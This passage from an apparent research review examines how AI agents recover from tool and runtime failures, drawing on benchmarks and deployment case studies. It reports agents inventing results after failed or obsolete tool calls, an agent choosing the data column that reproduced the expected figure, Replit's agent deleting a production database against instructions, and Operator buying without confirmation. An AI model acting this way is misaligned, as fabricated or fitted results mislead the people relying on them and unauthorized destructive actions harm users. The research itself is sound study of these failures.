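They then wrote a dictionary of more than 55 specific failures and their remedies, drawing on developer forums, tool documentation, engineering blogs and research papers. After a server error, for example, the agent should retry, waiting longer each time, and stop after three or four attempts. If it is denied permission, it should report the problem without retrying.

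The training examples come from tool-use tasks in ToolBench, a public collection. Each run was cut at its first error. GPT-5 then received the task, the tools, the error and the dictionary, and wrote a continuation in which the agent recovers or explains why it can't. A "Recovery:" label marks each corrective step. The final set has about 50,000 runs, 80% of which contain failures.

They fine-tuned four open models on these runs with the objective

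$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}.$$

The first term is the usual penalty for giving low probability to the text of a successful run. The second applies the same penalty only to the text after the recovery labels, so the weight $\lambda$ controls how much extra the corrective steps count. The written recoveries seem to matter. Vuddanti and colleagues report, without giving figures, that models trained on failures without them tended to retry once and then failed to switch tools when they should have.

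When an error occurs at run time, the system finds the most similar failure in the dictionary and applies its remedy.

On the researchers' own benchmark, PaladinEval, Gemma 3 12B recovered from 23.75% of failures before training and 89.86% with PALADIN, according to the abstract (the results table gives 89.68%). The dictionary counts as workflow documentation as this report uses the term, so the gain combines the effects of training and documentation. The next table separates them as far as the published results allow. In the "remedies only" column, a critic model checked each result and, when it found an error, directed the agent to a list of suitable remedies. The agents in that column apparently had no recovery training.

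| Model | Neither | Remedies only, with a critic | Training only | Training and remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 63.4% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 76.3% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7% | 81.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 89.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

For all four models, written remedies without training led to more recoveries than training without remedies, and combining the two led to the most. This agrees with *Bench2Robust*, where help during a run and training also complemented each other. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the remedies, because the critic also helped the agent notice errors and allowed up to three attempts at each. One caption describes the training-only runs as a test on unseen errors, so those figures may come from different tasks.

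All of these rates depend heavily on GPT-5, which wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the runs against a list of expected recovery strategies. An agent trained to imitate GPT-5's recoveries might score well partly because its recoveries resemble the grader's own. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026) later tried recovery methods on three live services in *Recoverability Has a Law*, but reported the results only qualitatively because the runs were few and the services' behaviour kept changing.

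### What PALADIN's tests on unseen cases establish

Vuddanti and colleagues claim that PALADIN keeps 95.2% of its recovery performance on tools that were not in its training. If so, the recovery rate for Gemma would be about 85% on those tools. The test used the same simulator and error taxonomy, so it covers new instances of known failures. The paper gives the 95.2% figure only in its summary passages and has no table for it.

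In this test, the agents handled malformed outputs and mismatched formats well on new tools. Most of the remaining errors involved logins and pagination, the way a service splits long results into pages. A malformed reply looks much the same whichever service sends it, but each service has its own login rules, and an agent needs documentation for details like these.

The other claim is that PALADIN recovers from errors it has never seen. The paper describes a separate set of tasks with errors that are not in the dictionary, which could have tested this. But of the 12 PALADIN scores it reports for these tasks, 11 match the main benchmark table after rounding, including recovery rates of 79.8%, 89.7%, 94.7% and 96.1%. Two different sets of tasks are unlikely to produce so many matching scores, so the passage probably repeats the main results by mistake. The paper also doesn't describe how the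 new errors differ from the 55 in the dictionary, and an error that isn't in the dictionary can still closely resemble one that is.

PaladinEval injects a single failure into each run, so it can't test new combinations of failures either. The evidence supports some transfer to new tools, though other researchers can't check the figure from the paper. It doesn't settle whether training carries over in other ways.

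### Runtime errors left out of training

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between kinds of failure more directly, by leaving a whole group of failures out of training. The benchmark has 199 short tasks from five existing tool-use tests, and 22 ways of disturbing those tasks, which fall into four groups.

| What changes | Types | Examples | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
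| The text the agent reads | 4 | Typing errors, reworded tool descriptions | yes |
| The tools on offer | 6 | Two tools with the same name | yes |
| Information for choosing between tools | 6 | A name that suggests a cheap tool when the description lists a higher cost | yes |
| The tool's response | 6 | Timeout, rate limit, server error, malformed reply | no |

The training method comes from robotics, where engineers randomly vary the lighting, friction and other conditions of a simulation so that real conditions fall within the range. Zhou and colleagues started with an existing reinforcement learning recipe for training a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to use tools. The model makes several attempts at each example, and training makes the better attempts more likely. They replaced the 4,000 ordinary examples with disturbed ones and kept the rest of the recipe. They left out runtime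 errors because those occur only when a tool runs, and the examples were fixed text.

In the runtime-error tests, the agent's first call always fails, and the agent gets credit only if its next turn contains the correct call. The table includes a model that learned by imitating ordinary examples, without reinforcement learning.

| Qwen2.5 3B | No disturbance | Six runtime errors, average | Timeout | Rate limit | Server error |
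|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 60.8% | 37.1% | 54.3% | 19.1% | 39.7% |
| Imitation of ordinary examples | 59.8% | 2.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary examples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 47.7% | 7.0% | 33.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, disturbed examples | 64.3% | 41.2% | 54.8% | 19.1% | 47.2% |

In the last two rows, errors lowered performance by 31.5 points for the model with ordinary training and by 23.1 points for the model with disturbed training. The disturbed examples therefore reduced the drop by about 27%, even though none of them contained a runtime error. Zhou and colleagues call this their most surprising finding.

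The top row shows that before any tool training, the same model lost 23.7 points to runtime errors, almost exactly what it lost after training on disturbed examples. Its accuracy after a timeout or a rate limit was also nearly the same in both cases. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore be an existing ability that ordinary training damages and training on disturbed examples preserves. Some improvement may also be real, since accuracy after server errors rose by 7.5 points over the original model, but each of these figures has a margin of error of about 7 points.

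Training the model to imitate ordinary examples barely changed its accuracy when nothing went wrong, but damaged its ability to recover from errors. After an error, the trained model made the correct call only about 2% of the time. A developer who tested it only on working tools would not have noticed this damage.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the transfer to persistence. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model failed 808 runtime-error trials and made no tool call in 47.0% of them, often telling the user to try again later. After training on disturbed examples, it failed 702 and made no tool call in 34.2% of them. Persistence would help with any failure that clears on a retry, whatever its cause, but would do little for one that needs a different fix. The benchmark can't measure the harm of retrying too much because repeating the correct call always earns credit. An agent that stops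 after its login is rejected scores zero, although Woo and colleagues would count stopping as correct. OpenAI's o4-mini made the correct call after 62.3% of timeouts but only 9.5% of login errors, perhaps because it predicted that the same login would fail again.

In a smaller but more controlled experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained one model on disturbed text and disturbed sets of tools, and a second on those plus misleading information about tools, with the same number of examples. When tested on misleading information, a model with ordinary training got 18.8% right, the first model got 23.0%, and the second got 30.3%. So training on other kinds of disturbance gave roughly a third of the gain that came from including misleading information. The test used traps in tool descriptions rather than failed calls, so the same proportion may not hold for tool failures.

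### When the timeout comes back

In the standard timeout test, the error occurs once. When Zhou and colleagues made it recur on retries, up to three times in all, recovery fell from 47.7% to 14.6% for the 3-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary examples. They don't report the same test for the model trained on disturbances or for any larger model.

The fall is large, but it may not mean that repeated errors confuse the model. To get past three timeouts, the agent has to retry three times in a row. If it did so with a probability of 47.7% each time, it would succeed in

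$$0.477^3 \approx 10.9\%$$

of runs, which is slightly below the measured rate. Even a moderate tendency to give up is costly when an error recurs.

Zhou and colleagues also combined a typing error with misleading information about a tool, again using the model with ordinary training. Accuracy was 6.9% whether the misleading information appeared alone or with the typing error, but it had little room to fall further. Neither experiment tests transfer to new combinations, because the model wasn't trained on the individual failures. PALADIN's benchmark doesn't test it either, so we don't know whether an agent that has learned to handle two failures separately can handle them together.

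### Learning to adapt and learning to stop

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B in a fixed simulated environment and then changed it. The tasks were simple map searches and calculations. One agent learned by imitating successful runs. Another learned through reinforcement, with rewards for correct answers and formatting, and saw basic error codes when its calls failed. Both did very well as long as the tools behaved as they had in training.

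Changing the results from structured data to tables or plain text logs did little harm to either agent. Lv and colleagues also made the main tool return an error message or an empty result while another tool could still do the job. Both agents did worse after empty results, which give no warning, and the decline grew with further training. The better an agent fitted its training environment, the less it explored when something unexpected happened.

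The agents differed most when a tool returned a message that it was obsolete and named a replacement. The agent trained by reinforcement learning usually switched to the replacement, while the one trained by imitation often treated the message as a success and invented the result it had expected. The imitation-trained agent had learned only from runs in which every call worked, so it had never needed to check whether a call had failed. In this test, the model lost 8.5 points of accuracy before training and 45.3 after 800 steps of imitation training.

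When a necessary tool failed permanently and no other could replace it, neither agent was good at refusing to answer. The imitation agent ignored the error. The other agent often acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues suggest that its rewards were designed as if every task had a solution, so it never had a reason to stop.

They then added disturbed runs to the imitation training, with the correct response to each disturbance. The runs took three forms: unexpected replies followed by a correction, fatal errors followed by a refusal, and changed tool names and descriptions. They trained models on one form at a time to see how far the training carried over to the others.

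| Disturbances added to training | Change in accuracy, tool replaced | Correct refusals, fatal error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −45.3 points | 0.2% |
| Unexpected replies | −3.2 | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors | −36.5 | 99.2% |
| Changed names and descriptions | −34.2 | 2.1% |
| All three | −5.3 | 99.6% |

Training on unexpected replies nearly eliminated the loss when a tool was replaced, but the agent still almost never refused after a fatal error. Training on fatal errors produced the opposite pattern. Lv and colleagues kept the specific patterns in the test out of the training data, but the training included the same kind of disturbance, so the large gains probably reflect transfer to new instances of a familiar kind of failure. The small gains show that little carried over to another kind of failure, at least when that failure needed a different response.

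Transfer between kinds was sometimes stronger. In another test, Lv and colleagues reversed the order in which the agent had to use two tools, and the documentation described the new order. An agent trained by imitation without disturbances lost 28.0 points. Adding only examples with changed names and descriptions reduced the loss to 10.6 points, although none of those examples concerned the order of the tools. An agent that can't rely on familiar names has to read the descriptions, which also give the new order.

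Agents may carry over general habits, such as retrying or reading the documentation, more readily than specific remedies, which would fit the results of both this study and AgentRobustBench. A habit helps if the new failure happens to call for it, but an agent that has learned to retry may keep retrying after a fatal error. The evidence comes from small models, though, and larger models may be better at working out responses they never saw in training.

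## Evidence from work outside curated tasks

Most of the results so far come from curated tasks, which researchers chose, cleaned and supplied with a checkable answer. Controlled experiments on these tasks can trace a difference to one cause, but only for failures that researchers thought to produce. Observing agents at work can reveal unplanned failures and, if the records are complete, how often agents recover from them. It seldom reveals why they recover or fail, because there is usually no comparison group. A single incident is even weaker evidence, since it shows that something can happen but not how often.

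### What curation removes

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain unusually clearly how they selected tasks for *SciWorkBench*, a benchmark in which agents analyse scientific data, some of it raw or imperfect. They kept 98 of the 647 candidate tasks they received, or about 15%. Independent experts reviewed the tasks for validity, realism, complete instructions and possible shortcuts, and trial runs with agents confirmed that each task could be completed and graded. The agents worked in a container with every required library installed and no internet access.

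This care matters because, if the instructions are incomplete, two sensible agents may give different answers and only one will get credit. In τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore used only the other 26. On this smaller set, almost all the models tested looked better at predicting their own success. An agent that solves a task and is confident about it looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

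The same steps also remove many of the situations in which undocumented failures arise. An agent can't run into a missing library if somebody has installed every library the task requires, and it doesn't have to notice a gap in its instructions if experts have already filled it. Because every task has a solution, the agent never has to recognize an impossible one. Benchmark runs usually start from a fresh copy of the environment, without the old files and half-finished changes that accumulate in a system people use. Fault injection reintroduces only some of these failures.

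Curated tasks aren't necessarily easier than ordinary work. The best agent on SciWorkBench, which involves analysing raw experimental data, had a mean score of only 57.4, and much of what people ask agents to do is simpler. Scores also depend on the harness. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 22.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 37.6 in Codex, while GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex. A company therefore can't tell from these scores whether either model will do better or worse in the company's own harness.

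### Fifteen models and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more capable, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran the agents on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and code. Each agent attempted each task five times under normal conditions, and the researchers computed twelve metrics in four groups.

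| Group | Metrics | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 4 | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions, a similar order of actions and a similar cost |
| Robustness | 3 | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | 3 | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures |
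| Safety | 2 | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are |

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability, an average of the first three groups, improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA.

Tool faults are the part of this closest to our question, and here nearly all the models did well. The metric divides accuracy with injected faults by accuracy without them:

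$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\,1\right).$$

Most models scored close to 1, which seems hard to square with the large losses on ToolMaze and similar benchmarks. The way the faults were injected probably explains much of the difference. In the published pseudocode, each tool call has a 20% chance of a fault, but the software around the tool then tries to recover up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent sees a fault only if all three attempts fail, which happens in

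$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 2.1\%$$

of calls. In a run of ten calls, the chance of at least one visible fault is then $1 - 0.979^{10}$, or about 19%. An agent that failed the task every time it saw a fault would still keep about 81% of its accuracy. (The accompanying text describes the retries as the agent's own, so agents may have seen more faults than this if the experiments differed from the pseudocode.)

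The faults were also mostly of the kind that agents handle best. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network errors made up 90% of them, and truncated, malformed or empty responses made up the other 10%. When an agent repeats a failed call, the software again decides at random whether the call fails, so the retry almost always works. A high score is good evidence that agents can get past an occasional error that is clearly signalled, transient and familiar, but weak evidence that they can recover from persistent or undocumented failures.

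The test of changed data formats has a similar limit. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields and reformatted dates and times, but when they renamed a tool's parameters they also updated the tool's definition, so the agent's documentation was still correct. A real service may rename a parameter and leave its documentation unchanged for weeks. The researchers acknowledge that their changes cover only a small part of what agents encounter in deployment and exclude new API versions and database migrations.

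Their results on consistency may be more useful for judging how agents would handle a novel failure. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p_t$ of its attempts at task $t$, its outcome consistency is $(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$. This is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. These runs had no injected faults, but agents probably wouldn't become more consistent when something broke. One successful recovery is therefore weak evidence that the same agent would recover again.

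When no remedy is written down, an agent can also help by recognizing that it is likely to fail and asking a person to take over. Newer models are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer on average to their success rate. But an agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its user can't tell which answers to check. Models have generally become better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models do worse than earlier ones.

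### Tidy and messy tasks

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the AI evaluation organisation METR studied how much messy conditions hinder agents. It scored each task's messiness by counting how many of 16 properties the task had. These properties tend to make real work harder, and include a novel situation, a resource that can run out, and a need for real-time coordination.

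On METR's main set of tasks, agents did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict. The slope was −0.081, which seems to mean that each additional messy property lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. However, agents improved at similar rates on messier and tidier tasks up to May 2025, and METR found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

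This is mildly encouraging, but the tasks cover only the less messy end of the scale. The average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, so the trend may not hold for work with ten or twelve of these properties. Novelty is also only one of the 16 properties, and the total doesn't show how much of the loss it causes. A tight deadline can make a task messy even if the agent's documentation covers everything that goes wrong.

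### Gaps in published research

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, studied agents working from incomplete instructions. Their benchmark, AutoMat, has 85 claims from ten papers. The agent gets a claim, the paper and sometimes code or data, and has to run the calculations that would support or undermine the claim. AutoMat is still curated, because experts checked 96 candidate claims and dropped 11, and the rest are believed to be reproducible. But the researchers injected no faults. The agents' difficulties came from settings that specialists leave out of papers because their colleagues know them, and from files that didn't quite match the claim.

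The best of five agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 53% of the claims, and the worst, Codex with GPT-5.4, on 23%. A model graded the runs from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or more counted as success. The model had access to an expert's procedure that the agents couldn't see. On 40 runs that experts also graded, the model's grades were within one point of theirs 80% of the time and tended to be lower.

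Agents succeeded on 37% to 71% of the claims that came with essential code, data or trained models. When they had to work out the procedure mainly from the paper's text, every agent except Claude Code with Opus had a success rate near zero. The code seems to have documented the missing steps. But this is an observational comparison between different claims, and the ones that came with code may have been easier anyway.

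A further test suggests that procedural details were missing. Opus 4.6 read all the material for each claim but couldn't run anything. It identified the expected result for 73 of the 85 claims and scored 4.88 out of 5 for understanding them, but only 3.83 for recovering the exact parameters. It often missed settings the paper didn't state, steps for preparing the data, or which of several files to use. General scientific knowledge can narrow down such details, but someone still has to supply the values.

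In one failed run, the agent had to simulate an extra bromine atom moving through a crystal. The supplied files instead described the movement of a vacancy, the empty site left by a missing atom. The agent noticed this and correctly explained that it needed a structure of 161 atoms but had one of 159. It also noticed that the other files described a crystal of the wrong size. It downloaded some of the data it needed and began a script to add the extra atom. It gave up 8 minutes and 40 seconds into a run with a 72-hour limit, citing the missing input files, the missing starting structures and the work needed to create them.

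This agent diagnosed the problem accurately but didn't come up with a workable fallback. Its prompt included instructions to expect long simulations and to try to fix incomplete code before declaring a claim irreproducible. This general encouragement to recover was evidently not enough without a procedure for building the missing structures. The agent stated exactly what was missing in its report, which would still have been useful to a colleague, but it decided that nothing could be done after using only about 0.2% of its time.

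Another agent stopped because it guessed two file names incorrectly. It needed three data files, one for each element in the crystal. The bromine file was version 1.4, and the agent assumed that the caesium and lead files were too, although both were version 1. It requested files that didn't exist, received explicit and accurate "not found" errors, and concluded that the data was unavailable rather than that its file names were wrong. A line listing the three names would have prevented the failure.

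A third agent made a mistake but still received a 4, which counts as a success. The claim was that a trained model predicts the phases of certain alloys with an accuracy of about 0.89 within a given temperature range. The agent didn't know which of the 35 input columns held the temperature, so it tried several combinations of column and range and kept the one whose result, 0.8894, was closest to the published figure. The temperature was in the last column, and the agent had chosen another. Nothing returned an error, and the one available check, comparison with the expected answer, had led the agent to the wrong column. At work, an agent that knows what result its user hopes for could go wrong in the same way.

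Huang and colleagues also built an agent with a fixed routine for failures. When a step failed, a new model session read the error and chose whether to repeat the step, change it, skip it or abandon the run, with at most three attempts per step. This agent did no better than Claude Code with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6; the two tied on 44.7% of the claims and won about equally often on the rest. The grader reported execution failures in 40.0% of the runs with the routine and 29.4% of those without it, although its failure labels agreed only moderately with those of experts. Huang and colleagues suggest that the routine left less room for improvised repairs. The routine also contained no information about how to fix any particular failure.

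### Repairs on a working platform

In *Pegasus AI Studio*, Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) report more successful repairs on a platform for large scientific computations. The platform is built on Pegasus, which divides a computation into jobs and plans where each will run. A scheduler called HTCondor places the jobs on shared machines. In an earlier study of twelve such computations, the team found that much of the effort went into containers, schedulers, data transfers and software environments. SciWorkBench avoids many of these problems by installing every library in advance.

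The platform's agents share a written knowledge base that includes procedures for common tasks and a table of recurring failures, each with an error signature, a cause and a fix. One entry covers a job that fails because it has no access key for a data service. The user has set the key in their own session, but HTCondor starts each job in a clean environment, so the job doesn't receive it. The error message doesn't show this cause. The fix is to add the key to the job's settings when the workflow is generated. The agents can also read the state of each job and the scheduler's reason for putting it on hold.

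In one case, an agent updating an old weather-radar workflow encountered three faults. The workflow used a container program that the platform doesn't permit, an old configuration file left in the working directory silently overrode the current settings, and a helper program built for newer system software crashed inside an older container. Fixing only one of these would have left the workflow broken. The agent found all three from the job and scheduler records, and the final run completed all 86 jobs. A malformed address in a list of planned file transfers revealed the leftover configuration file, a fault that a freshly reset environment would be unlikely to produce.

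The most detailed record of a repair involves a workflow that reconstructs images of the black hole in the galaxy M87. The workflow needed four containers, most with software from around 2019, but three of the four had not been built successfully. Nobody seems to have noticed until the workflow tried to transfer the containers to the machines that would use them. It failed at that step in two successive runs, and the user then asked the agent for help.

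The agent read the failure report and logs and identified the missing containers. With the user's approval it began to rebuild them, which exposed three more faults. The package installer couldn't switch to the restricted account it normally uses, an archived software package was no longer at its old address, and the build deleted a file before a later step needed it. The agent corrected the build instructions and checked each container by loading the software inside it. The next run completed all 55 jobs less than an hour after the first failure, by which time the user had sent two messages.

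The old package's address returned the same "not found" error that had stopped the AutoMat agent when it searched for data files, but this agent found a way around it. We can't attribute the difference to the knowledge base, because the two agents had different tasks, tools and instructions, and one of them had a user to approve its repairs.

When a container for analysing brain recordings failed on the same platform's varied machines, an agent running the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 bundled the required Python libraries and sent them with the data instead. The final run completed all 127 jobs.

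These cases show that agents with written help can repair several unplanned faults in a row, but not how often this happens or how much that help contributed. Thareja and colleagues describe their evidence as observational and say it doesn't quantify the effort saved. They didn't run a version without the knowledge base, and they don't say which faults already had an entry when they occurred. They also chose cases where they could link a platform feature to an outcome, and every case they describe in detail ended in a completed run.

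The platform's history also includes a quiet failure that the developers, not an agent, dealt with. A step that usually fetched data in seconds occupied a machine for forty minutes while the user's page showed no problem. Afterwards, so that similar failures would be noticed in future, the developers added a check that flags any step that has run for at least ten minutes and five times as long as usual.

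The documentation has also been wrong. The developers once maintained two copies of the knowledge base by hand, and the copies came to recommend different container programs, one of which the platform's restrictions rule out. An agent given the wrong copy would have had a documented fix that couldn't work. The developers now keep a single copy, and an automatic test rejects any new version of the application that contains a second one.

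### Accidents

The best-known evidence about deployed agents comes from accidents. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite written instructions not to, and a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation. Neither is a clear example of an undocumented failure. Replit's agent already had the relevant instructions, so more documentation might not have helped.

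A dispute over Air Canada's website chatbot has a fuller public record because it reached a tribunal in British Columbia. A customer asked the chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling to a funeral, and it told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. He bought a full-price ticket, travelled and asked for the refund, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow refunds after travel.

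This case involved a chatbot answering a question, with no reported tool failure, but we can follow the same stages. The airline's policy contained the correct rule, and the chatbot gave a different one in a well-formed reply with no sign of doubt. Nothing in the system flagged the contradiction, and the customer had no reason to suspect it. The error surfaced only when he claimed the refund, after he had spent the money. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that he should have checked elsewhere, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages. The remedy came from outside the system and compensated the customer, but it did not prevent the mistake.

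Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have revealed the problems with Replit's agent and Operator before release. For Replit, they suggest rewording the instruction not to delete the database and checking whether the agent still obeys. The test is sensible, but they chose it after learning what had gone wrong, and they report no tests of the systems involved. A developer who hadn't thought of that failure might have tested a different instruction.

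Reported accidents are also a poor guide to how often agents fail to recover, since a recovery usually leaves only a few lines in a log. Suppose an agent recovers from 90 of 100 failures and the other 10 cause accidents. If the public hears about half of the accidents but only 1% of the recoveries, we would expect to hear of 5 accidents for every 0.9 recoveries, so about 85% of the known cases would be accidents. Developers' case studies tend to be biased the other way, because developers have more reason to write up the repairs that worked. Combining the two kinds of report wouldn't give us a recovery rate either.

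### What production records could show

A record of every failure in a deployed system, including those the agent fixed, would avoid much of this bias. The production figures reported earlier, such as the fall in support tickets at Tencent, measure the effect of a whole system and don't separate documented failures from undocumented ones. Controlled tests on live services come closer to what we need. Dip and colleagues sent mistaken requests to public research services and showed that real services do ignore such requests without warning, although the researchers still chose which mistakes to send.

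Thareja and colleagues' platform is designed to collect suitable data. When a run fails, it records whether the user asked the agent for help, whether they reran the workflow and how the rerun ended. It then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. The researchers had not yet gathered any of this feedback for evaluation when they published.

The knowledge base keeps its version history, so researchers could check whether each failure had an entry when it occurred. Comparing recovery rates for failures with and without entries would bring back the selection problem. It would be better to compare recovery rates for the same kind of failure before and after somebody wrote its entry. This keeps the kind of failure fixed, as the controlled experiments do, but uses failures that arose naturally. Some of the change might come from a newer model or more experienced users. If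 the developers added entries for different failures at different times, researchers could partly allow for these effects by tracking recovery rates over the same period for failures that did not yet have entries.

A failure that happens only once gives no such comparison. Researchers could still pool the first occurrence of every kind of failure, since most of these would have had no entry, and count how many the agent recovered from. This would give a direct estimate of $r_u$, the recovery rate on undocumented failures. It would still miss many quiet failures, such as a workflow that completes every job but produces a wrong result, because the platform opens a record only when a run fails.
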